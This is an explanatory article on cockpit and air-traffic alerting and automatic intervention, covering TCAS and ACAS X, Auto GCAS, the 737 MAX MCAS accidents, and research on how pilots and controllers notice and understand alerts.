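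Better wording can remove some errors. Older versions of TCAS II used "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell crews to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster instead. A study identified 15 such opposite responses in French airspace alone in 2004 and 2005. The phrase did not specify whether to increase or reduce vertical speed, so pilots still had to make part of the choice that a command is meant to remove. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off", which the FAA says makes the required reduction clearer. Clear wording is not enough, however, because "Level off" made up 64% of the first advisories in the radar study and compliance was still poor.

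Training is one response. The airline association IATA planned to add measures of compliance to its flight-data dashboard in 2025 so that airlines could track their own crews. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. Designers could also change when and how the system issues commands.

### Computing the commands instead of writing rules

Engineers wrote TCAS II as a long list of rules and thresholds. For ACAS X, which the FAA has funded since 2009, they instead specified how bad each outcome would be and how aircraft are likely to move. A computer then used dynamic programming to work out the best action for each situation and stored the results in a table. This method treats the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

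In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, five quantities define the state in the table: the time to closest approach, the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and the command already in force. The last is there because changing a command is more disruptive than giving it for the first time. For each state the computer applies this rule:

cost of a state = the lowest value, over all possible actions, of (immediate cost of the action + average cost of the states that could follow)

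The average weights each following state by its probability. The calculation starts at closest approach, when it is clear whether the aircraft have collided, and works backwards in time. When it reaches a state 30 seconds before that point, it already has the lowest cost for every state that could come next.

As an invented example, suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision, 20 to an alert and 50 to a reversal. If staying silent for now leaves a collision risk of 1 in 100 and an alert cuts it to 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is 100 for silence and 20 + 10 = 30 for the alert, so the system alerts. If the risks are ten times smaller, the expected penalty is 10 for silence and 21 for the alert, so it waits. Reversing a command to cut the risk from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 has an expected penalty of 60, against 30 for keeping the original command. If the original command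 has a 2% risk of collision, its expected penalty rises to 200 and reversing becomes the better option. People still make the value judgements by setting the penalties.

If ACAS Xa stays silent, it can still alert a second later. It therefore tends to alert earlier than TCAS II in dangerous encounters and to hold back in others.

The computer also has to predict how the pilot will respond. If the model assumed that every pilot responds after exactly 5 seconds, the table could rely on a precision that real crews don't have. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, who worked on the research behind ACAS X, modeled the pilot's response as random. For example, a pilot with a one in six chance of starting to respond in each second takes 5 seconds on average, but has a 16% chance of still not responding after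 10. A table computed for such pilots has to allow for slow responses. This model is still a simplification, because real responses also vary with altitude, vertical speed and the type of command.

The aircraft carries the finished table and does not learn in flight, so the same inputs always give the same command. Because its sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xa estimates a range of possible positions and speeds each second and uses them to look up the penalty for each action. It then adds penalties for circumstances such as height above the ground and any command the other aircraft has already announced, and selects the action with the lowest total.

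EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the result with TCAS II in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS II |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit when pilots follow commands | 16–24% greater |
| Safety benefit when one pilot does not | About 47% greater |
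| Number of resolution advisories | About 60% lower |

When pilots followed ACAS Xa's instructions, the collision risk was about 4% of what it would have been with no system. The 16–24% improvement over TCAS II implies that the older system left roughly 5% of the risk, so ACAS Xa removes part of a risk that was already small. American studies found a similar pattern, with a 20% improvement in safety and 65% fewer alerts.

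TCAS II did better in some cases. It was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. It also issued a resolution advisory in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. The encounters without a resolution advisory all involved very slow convergence, and simulations showed no harm to safety from omitting it. ACAS Xa failed to give a traffic advisory at least 5 seconds before a resolution advisory in 104 encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS II, so more crews would get the resolution advisory with little preparation.

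These simulations used a standard pilot, who responds as the designers intend, and one who does not respond at all. Neither model covers crews who respond weakly or in the wrong direction, and the radar study found many such crews. The 47% result is encouraging because it shows that a better table can partly make up for a crew who ignore it, but there is no operational record to check it against. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* admitted ACAS Xa as a standard from November 2022, and Europe approved it in March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there.

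### When the command is wrong

TCAS II occasionally commands a manoeuvre to avoid an aircraft that isn't there. If a fault lets it receive its own transponder's replies, it can track its own aircraft as an intruder at the same position and altitude. The crew can't recognise this in time and have to follow the command, which may take them far from their assigned altitude. Correct commands can also look wrong, such as one to climb through the altitude of an aircraft above. EUROCONTROL tells pilots not to assess whether a command is necessary, since only later analysis of the data can establish that reliably. This instruction makes sense only if wrong commands are rare or do little harm.

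In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder tested what happens when commands are less reliable. They used in-flight icing, where a wrong diagnosis is dangerous because the right response to one kind of stall makes the other worse. The pilot recovers from a stall caused by ice on the wing by lowering the nose and adding power, but must pull the nose up if the stall is caused by ice on the tailplane.

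In a study by Sarter and Schroeder, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

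The groups were small, but the result is a serious problem for commands in general. An inaccurate status display also misleads pilots, but they can compare its diagnosis with how the aircraft is behaving. A pilot who receives only an instruction has less to compare. This criticism applies less to TCAS II because it measures range and altitude directly, while an icing system has to infer where the ice is and how it is affecting the aircraft. An unnecessary TCAS command also usually leads to only a small change of altitude, whereas a wrong response to icing can cause a crash.

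How reliable a command has to be depends on how much it helps when right and harms when wrong, compared with a status display. If a wrong command does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, commands must be right more than about 91% of the time to be worth giving. When a collision is 30 seconds away, the benefit of a right command is large, because a crew with only a status display may not decide in time. In the diversion experiment the benefit was close to nothing, since pilots decided no faster with recommendations than with highlighted information. A command for that kind of decision would have to be right almost always.

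## The case for letting the machine act when time runs out

A command helps only an operator who can carry it out. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists the signals he received as it fell. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three orders to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The cockpit voice gave an informing alert, "altitude, altitude", just above 11,000 feet and a commanding one, "pull up", at about 8,000. He responded to none of them. The aircraft then rolled level and pulled out of the dive by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

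A better alert would not have helped this pilot. Other pilots are conscious but disoriented. A pilot who wrongly believes the wings are level may distrust a correct alert, or may pull back in a steep bank and tighten the turn instead of climbing. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) give this as one reason warnings alone did not solve the problem for the US Air Force, along with false alarms, which wore down pilots' trust. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

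With automatic intervention, the only large term left in the lead-time inequality is the time the aircraft needs to respond. The same reasoning supports train protection systems and automatic braking in cars.

### How Auto GCAS picks its moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, saved the student. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and it entered service on F-16s in late 2014. It needs no extra sensors. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a 2009 set of NASA slides by Skoog, describes how it works.

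The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights. The software scans the part of the map that the aircraft could soon reach and keeps only the highest point at each distance. This produces a simple profile of the ground ahead. The profile is cautious because a hill slightly to one side counts as if it were in the way.

Meanwhile, the software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now. It models a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb, using the aircraft's weight, the equipment it is carrying and its available thrust. The system acts only when this escape path is about to touch the margin for error above the terrain profile.

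The system has to track whether the aircraft can still recover, which is a different test from whether it is about to hit something. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed, but no braking can save it. For an aircraft, the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states moves with speed, dive angle and bank.

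Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the boundary, so an alert pilot can see that the system is about to engage. If the pilot does nothing, the autopilot takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot can override it. In another version, pilots who realise they are disoriented trigger the recovery themselves and the machine flies it.

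### Why avoiding collisions comes last

Auto GCAS has three design requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Unless a recovery is reasonably certain to help, the software must leave the aircraft alone, even if that means a crash it might have prevented. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version, gives the example of an aircraft whose attitude sensors the software cannot verify. The system switches itself off, because a recovery based on incorrect readings of which way is up could fly the aircraft into the ground.

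The second requirement outranks the third because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. If the system keeps taking control during low flying, pilots will leave it off, and then it cannot save anyone.

Designers of warnings usually allow for slow human responses by alerting earlier, which causes more nuisance alerts. Auto GCAS doesn't depend on a human response, so it can act later. To find out how much later, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues call the resulting window the "nuisance budget". It opens when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and closes when the aircraft's hardest recovery would only just clear the ground. Any error in the map, the navigation or the autopilot uses up part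 of that window.

Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because the same height can be comfortable in level flight and fatal in a dive. The strength of the pull matters too, as a rough calculation shows. For an aircraft at speed V in a dive at angle γ, pulling n times the force of gravity g:

height lost ≈ V² × (1 − cos γ) ÷ (g × (n − 1))

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots loses about 470 feet in a 5 g pull-out and about 1,900 feet in a 2 g one. It is descending at about 340 feet per second, so over flat ground the 5 g pull must start at least 1.4 seconds before impact and the 2 g pull at least 5.6 seconds before. These figures leave out the time to roll level and build up the pull. A pilot who means to pull out 3 seconds before impact would never notice an automatic system that pulls 5 g, but one that pulls 2 g would already have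 taken control.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked that it flew the manoeuvre they would have flown. These pilots had seen the system work many times, and squadron pilots may have been harder to win over. Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots might fly more aggressively because they expected the system to save them.

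### Thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft

On 2 December 2026, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the same figures, so either there have been no confirmed saves in three years or people are repeating an old count.

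Even the old count exceeds the projection cited in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), which was 11 aircraft and nine pilots saved over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. A tally of saves also leaves out unwanted activations, so it can't establish that the system meets its first two requirements. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. This is best read as a design figure, since Lyons and colleagues describe the system as designed to prevent "up to 98%" of historical accidents.

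The US Navy's newer F/A-18s already had a system that warned crews about terrain and guided them away from it. Even so, the Navy told Congress that Auto GCAS could have prevented multiple fatal accidents over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). Aviation Week later reported that the Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to those aircraft.

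The Navy has a related system for older F/A-18s that works through all three positions in order. Briggs (2026) explains in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* that the system gives visual and spoken warnings when a crash is nearly imminent, and levels the wings and pulls up only if the pilot has not responded. The pilot must still move the throttles because the system cannot control them. Testers used 16 of the 64 test flights to check that the system would not warn or act when it shouldn't.

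Civil aircraft are a harder case. In 2018 a test pilot who had worked on the fighter systems predicted that airliners would soon have them, but Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) they had no near-term plans to install them. A transport aircraft cannot pull up and climb as sharply as a fighter, so a system that could only recover straight ahead would have to act early and would often interrupt normal flying. But a transport aircraft can turn tightly at its lower speed, so civil designs predict several escape paths, typically a straight climb and climbing turns to either side.

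*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), written for the FAA, describes 53 test flights of such a system on a light aircraft with a commercially available autopilot. The system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and had few unwanted activations, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues think regulators could certify such a system. They accept that any safety system may cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and want regulators to weigh that risk against the deaths that now occur.

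### Autopilots that fly TCAS commands

Airliners already have a limited form of automatic intervention to prevent collisions with other aircraft. Normally, crews who receive a resolution advisory disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus's alternative, first certified on the A380 in 2009, keeps the autopilot engaged and has it fly the advisory. If the crew are already flying by hand, it shows them the pitch to follow. They can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

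TCAS II selects the manoeuvre whether the pilot or the autopilot flies it. An autopilot can respond every time with the delay and force used in TCAS II's calculations, so the aircraft gains the calculated separation. It also won't misunderstand the wording of the alert or follow a controller's instruction to do the opposite.

There is little public evidence of the effect in service, so the case rests mostly on this reasoning, but it is still strong because crews in the European radar study complied so poorly. The autopilot will fly a wrong command as precisely as a correct one, but crews are instructed to follow wrong commands too. LeClair and colleagues treat the FAA's existing guidance on connecting TCAS to autopilots as a precedent for civil Auto GCAS.

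### MCAS and the two 737 MAX accidents

The most damaging evidence against automatic intervention comes from the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they made the nose rise too easily. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS was designed to make the aircraft handle acceptably, not to rescue it at the last second as Auto GCAS does. But it did move a flight control without pilot approval when sensor readings indicated a dangerous condition.

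On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and on this flight it used the miscalibrated one. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again with the electric trim switches on his control wheel. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS started again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

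A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They used a pair of cut-out switches to turn off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and flew on to their destination. Their written report did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know about the remedy.

On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after take-off from Addis Ababa. By then Boeing had told airlines about the problem, and this crew did use the cut-out switches. They then had only a hand wheel to move the stabiliser, and they could not turn it against the force of the air at high speed. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

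No alert in either cockpit announced that MCAS was active. The bad sensor left the Lion Air crew dealing with a false stall warning, which shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and with messages that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed much closer to the cause. Boeing had meant every MAX to have this alert, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and left the correction for a later update. The alert did not work on Lion Air's aircraft, and the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

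### Four seconds

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to stop an unwanted MCAS activation. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by roughly 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have had to correct about 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten seconds would have had to correct the full 2.5 degrees of a single activation.

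The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. Its pilots therefore faced the stabiliser movement without the shaking column and conflicting displays that the failure would also cause. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for every alert a failure could set off when they estimate how pilots will respond. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic.

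The assumption that pilots would cope also led Boeing to rate an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, which allowed a design with a single sensor. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and dropped a requirement that the aircraft be pulling unusually high g-forces before the system could act. That requirement would have given MCAS a second source of evidence.

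Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in their October 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, including the design and its assumptions about pilots, the badly repaired sensor and the incomplete reporting of the previous flight. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the second accident to MCAS acting on false sensor data. The American and French agencies agreed about the role of MCAS but thought the Ethiopian investigators paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust. If the agencies were right, the crew's handling made the override harder to use, but that doesn't excuse a design that required near-perfect handling from a crew under that much pressure.

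### What separates the two designs

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS that is closer to Auto GCAS in several respects.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 | MCAS since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful data | Checks its data and stays inactive if it cannot trust them | Used one sensor without a cross-check | Compares two sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
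| Authority | A strong pull-up lasting until the aircraft is clear | 2.5 degrees, again and again | One activation for each episode of high angle of attack |
| Override | Pilot can override it or turn it off | Trim switches paused it; cut-out switches stopped it but left only the hand wheel | Pilot can always overcome it with the control column alone |
| What the crew know | Arrowheads show it approaching | No mention in the manuals and no dedicated alert | Manuals and simulator training cover it; every aircraft has the sensor disagreement alert |

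Authority is the least obvious of these. It depends on how often a system can act as well as how strongly. Auto GCAS makes a 5 g pull, which is far more violent than the small stabiliser movements MCAS made, but it hands the aircraft back after a few seconds. MCAS could keep repeating its movements, with no limit on the total. A cap on each action gives little protection if the system can repeat the action on the same false reading.

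The civil design that LeClair and colleagues studied limits Auto GCAS's authority in another way, by sending its request to a separate autopilot that flies only at its normal rates. Even so, they acknowledge that a single failure could become catastrophic if the crew lacked suitable alerts and procedures to help them step in quickly.

The original MCAS was weakest in this dependence on the crew. The argument for automatic intervention starts from the fact that people sometimes can't diagnose a problem and act within seconds. Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on pilots doing exactly that, during a failure that itself produced several misleading alerts. Auto GCAS relies much less on a quick rescue by the pilot because it is designed not to act when its data are doubtful. As a result, some crashes it might have prevented will still happen, but that is acceptable for a backup to a pilot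 who is usually flying well.

### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, addressed several of these failures. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments for significant design changes, and these assessments must consider realistic pilot response times and the effects of a failure on the whole aircraft. Manufacturers must disclose to the FAA any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. Pilots' manuals must describe how such a system works and what to do if it malfunctions.

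The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliner types after 27 December 2022 unless they had an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737 family lacks the kind of centralised system that other modern airliners use for this. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, and argued that giving them a different cockpit from the other versions would create new risks for pilots who flew both.

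In December 2022, Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the 2020 Act, and required two narrower changes to the MAX instead. One is a calculated angle-of-attack value to check against the two physical sensors. The other is a way for the crew to silence a false stall or overspeed warning. New MAX aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and airlines must fit them to existing aircraft within three years of that certification.

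The compromise gives MAX crews less help sorting out several alerts at once than the original law would have. But it deals with the two problems that Lion Air's crew faced from the start of their flight: a bad sensor with nothing to outvote it, and a stall warning they could not easily turn off.

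## Do operators notice and understand alerts?

The designers of older cockpits seem to have made warnings loud so that crews would not miss them. In *Guide lines for auditory warning systems on civil aircraft*, a 1982 paper for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, Patterson reported that the horns on a Boeing 727 put out about 100 times the acoustic power of the loudest alert he would have recommended. If a normal manoeuvre was about to set off a loud warning, one of the crew might keep a finger over the cancel button. When a warning came unexpectedly, the crew looked for the button before they looked for the fault. Once they had cancelled the sound, they could forget about the fault while they dealt with other things.

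In the lead-time inequality, noticing and understanding are separate terms. A very loud horn shortens the first and can lengthen the second.

### How loud is loud enough

Noise hides a sound mainly when the two are close in pitch. Patterson's method therefore looks only at the noise in a narrow band around each component of the alert, about 15% as wide as the component's frequency. On a jet's flight deck, where the noise is fairly smooth, the level at which a person can just hear the component is

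threshold in dB = 10 × log₁₀(0.15 × frequency in Hz) + noise level per hertz in dB

In noise of 50 dB per hertz, a sound component at 1,000 Hz becomes audible at about 72 dB and one at 4,000 Hz at about 78 dB. A sound 10 dB above this threshold is easy to hear, and one 15 dB above it is hard to miss. Raising the level further did not help people detect or recognise the sound. Patterson recommended 15 to 25 dB above the threshold, which is 87 to 97 dB for the 1,000 Hz component in this example.

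Current guidance for air traffic control is cruder. The FAA-funded *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025) recommends that alerts be at least 10 dB louder than the surrounding noise, with a maximum of 115 dB for emergencies and 90 dB for everything else. The 727's horns would be within the emergency limit. The handbook's more useful suggestion is that new equipment should measure the noise in the room and adjust its own volume.

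### Making a sound seem urgent

Loud sounds and fast sounds both seem urgent, but a fast sound can leave gaps for the crew to talk. Patterson built his alerts from pulses about 100 milliseconds long, each with a gradual start to avoid startling anyone. Pulses sound urgent when they are less than 150 milliseconds apart, but not when they are more than 300 milliseconds apart.

Patterson's prototype warning for an unsafe undercarriage played a six-pulse rhythm twice at moderate volume, followed by a short spoken message. The rhythm then became quieter and slower. If nobody had fixed the problem after a while, it came back louder and faster. The sound was on for less than a quarter of the time. Patterson had not tried the warning in an aircraft, so it illustrates his principles but is not evidence for them.

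Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, put numbers on the effect of tempo. Twelve psychology students ranked sounds by urgency and then scored each from 0 to 100. The scores fitted a power law:

perceived urgency = k × (property of the sound)^m

The exponent m was 0.69 for the number of repetitions, 0.61 for speed and 0.49 for total length. Doubling the speed therefore made a sound seem about 53% more urgent, while doubling its length added only about 40%. To double the urgency through length alone, a designer would need a sound four times as long, which is a poor use of time in an emergency. (More repetitions at the same speed also make a sound longer, so the effect of repetition is partly an effect of length.)

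Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991), in *Improving auditory warning design*, also found that pitch, rhythm and melody had consistent effects on how urgent a sound seemed. They then composed 13 warnings and predicted quite accurately how listeners would rank them. Most of this work measured opinions about sounds in a laboratory. Haas and Edworthy (1996), in *Designing urgency into auditory warnings using pitch, speed and loudness*, also timed responses, and people responded fastest to the high, fast, loud signals that they rated most urgent.

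All this helps only if the most urgent sounds signal the most urgent dangers. In 1982, Patterson found that some low-priority warnings on newer aircraft sounded more urgent than high-priority ones.

### Telling one alert from another

Some airliners of that time had as many as 16 different warning sounds. Patterson and a colleague had ten listeners learn ten of them. The listeners picked up four to six within a few trials, and each additional sound then took about five minutes of training. A week later they could still name seven on average, and they relearned the rest quickly.

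While learning, they identified the fire bell correctly 98% of the time but the take-off warning only 59% of the time. They often mistook the take-off warning, an intermittent horn, for the autopilot-disconnect alert, which resembles a siren starting up. Both sounds repeat 2.5 times a second, and people who heard only one of them went by the rhythm, although anyone who hears them one after the other can tell them apart. Patterson recommended no more than six sounds for emergencies, each with its own rhythm, and up to three softer ones for less urgent matters.

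When designers speed up an alert to show urgency, it can start to resemble another alert. Patterson's answer was to move some of the pulses closer together while keeping the overall pattern. The tones for US approach controllers don't have such patterns. According to *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021), the conflict alert is a 1,600 Hz tone that switches on and off every 60 milliseconds. The alert for an intruding aircraft has the same pitch but switches every 130 milliseconds, so controllers can tell the two apart only by tempo. The low-altitude warning is easier to recognise because it warbles between two pitches.

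Operators don't have to memorise what a spoken alert means. Patterson still wanted speech only as a backup in emergencies, with a few words following the tone, because speech is slow and a flight deck is already full of it. In *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers’ Response* (2016), Kearney, Li and Lin tested speech on 77 working controllers in Ireland, whose system used the same four beeps for three different dangers. For half of the controllers, they replaced the middle two beeps with a spoken word, such as "conflict" or "altitude".

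| Alert | Four beeps | Beeps with a spoken word |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft too close | 5.18 seconds | 2.56 seconds |
| Aircraft too low | 3.71 seconds | 2.78 seconds |
| Aircraft entering restricted airspace | 3.09 seconds | 2.68 seconds |

The times run from the start of the alert until the controller marked the right aircraft. The spoken word saved the most time for conflicts, probably because only the spoken word named them. The screen labelled the other two dangers by name.

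A saving of 2.6 seconds would be useful, but the controllers were looking at still pictures of a radar screen, had no radio to answer, and knew that an alert was coming. The comparison also favored speech, because Kearney and colleagues did not test three distinct tones, which might have done nearly as well as three words.

Sounds that carry their own meaning can also prompt people to act when they don't need to. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe a 1999 driving simulator study in which drivers reacted faster to such sounds than to conventional warnings, but also braked more often when no collision was imminent.

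### Colour, flashing and touch

People tend to read red text as more urgent than yellow or blue, and fast flashing as more urgent than slow. In one study that Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite, 240 flashes a minute was the most effective rate. Text flashing that fast is uncomfortable to read, so FAA guidance limits text to 20 to 60 flashes a minute and allows faster rates for symbols. Daylight in a control tower washes out colour, and on some radar displays a saturated red is dimmer than yellow, so the handbook suggests giving each priority its own shape as well.

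It also advises against relying on a visual signal alone for an urgent hazard, because a controller concentrating on a radio call can overlook something in plain view. Yet as of 2021, the US system for aircraft en route between airports signaled conflicts only by blinking, without any sound.

The best-known touch-based alert is the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the pilot's control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. It can reach a pilot whose eyes and ears are busy, through the control that the pilot needs to move. The vibration also feels something like the buffeting that often comes before a stall. However, a pilot can't easily ignore a false alert, as on the Lion Air flight.

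Experiments in automated cockpits suggest that people detect more failures, and detect them faster, when they can feel the alert, even if they are busy with a visual task. Air traffic control has not used vibrating alerts. Tower controllers move around, so they would have to wear the device, and an unexpected buzz on the wrist may startle them. People distinguish rhythms of vibration better than strengths, so a designer would probably signal urgency by tempo here too.

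### Not hearing an audible alert

Accident reports describe crews who did not react to an alarm. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* gives the two usual explanations. Crews may distrust a system that has given many false alerts, or the noise may stress them so much that they silence the alarm without working out what it means. A third possibility is inattentional deafness, in which crews never consciously hear the alarm because another task has taken up all their attention.

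*The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, but only seven noticed it during a harder one. Other researchers then made a listening task harder instead of a visual one, and found no such effect in four experiments.

Those people had no reason to listen for a tone, whereas operators know that alerts may come. In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) therefore told participants what to listen for. Twenty students guided aircraft along a route in a simplified air traffic control simulation, calculating each new heading mentally, and clicked on flashing notices beside other aircraft. A tone played every few seconds, and they had to press a button whenever it was the higher of two pitches.

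The students missed 29% of these target tones while guiding one aircraft and 46% while guiding two. The number of other aircraft on the screen, which ranged from a handful to 21, made no difference. Misses therefore seem to have depended more on how much the students had to work out than on clutter on the screen. The students also missed more of the flashing notices when guiding two aircraft, which suggests that replacing the tone with a light would not have solved the problem. In an earlier, easier version of the simulation, where the computer worked out the headings, people missed only about 6% of the tones.

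The target tone's volume did not cause the problem. If the background noise was spread evenly over the range of human hearing, Patterson's formula puts the tone more than 25 dB above the threshold, at or above the top of his recommended range.

Controllers would probably not miss 46% of real alerts. The students lost points for mistakes with the aircraft but none for ignoring the tones, which were plain beeps that signalled no danger. The second aircraft also always arrived halfway through a session, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. The students' pupils tended to be smaller just before a tone they missed, which is consistent with a brief lapse of attention. However, *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* also reported evidence of inattentional deafness in a simulator study of 28 general aviation pilots.

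### Telling people only what they don't know

If operators have little attention to spare, an alert that repeats what they already know wastes some of it. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested a system designed to avoid such repetition. They built a monitoring task called DroneWorld, in which a participant watches 24 changing numbers, six for each of four delivery drones, and clicks on any that become critical. Nothing on the screen changes colour or flashes, so the participant has to read the number or understand a spoken alert.

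Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Beforehand, participants read a briefing that covered either about 75% or about 30% of the problems. Everyone did ten scenes with each kind of briefing.

For 56 of the 114 participants, the system announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order in which the problems arose. When it ran out of speaking time, it could only beep. The other 58 heard alerts from a planning program that had a model of what they had been told in the briefing. If they had reason to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, the program might say only "battery low". It used the time saved to announce problems that the briefing had left out.

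| Problems the briefing covered | Detected with complete alerts | Detected with shorter, fitted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Most | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Few | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| All scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |

The gain came almost entirely from the scenes with little briefing. In the well-briefed scenes, the difference was small enough to be chance. Participants with the fitted alerts were also better at telling real problems from harmless readings, so they were not just clicking more freely. They were also about half a second faster in the scenes with little briefing.

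Participants coped well with the incomplete messages. They picked a right number first 93% of the time, whereas a listener who went only by the words of a shortened alert would have done so 29% of the time. By the end of the scene, they had found the problem after 95% of shortened alerts and 98% of full ones. Working out the missing part took them about 0.6 seconds after the alert ended, but the shortened alerts were more than a second shorter, so they still saved time.

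The theory behind the program predicted that the people who know most would gain most, because they can fill in the most gaps. The result didn't quite match this, probably because of how the two systems used their speaking time. The complete alerts covered 38% of the problems that the briefing had left out, and the fitted alerts covered 94%. The complete alerts covered none of the problems that came late in a scene. Participants who heard them caught only 47% of those late problems, while participants who heard the fitted alerts caught 90%.

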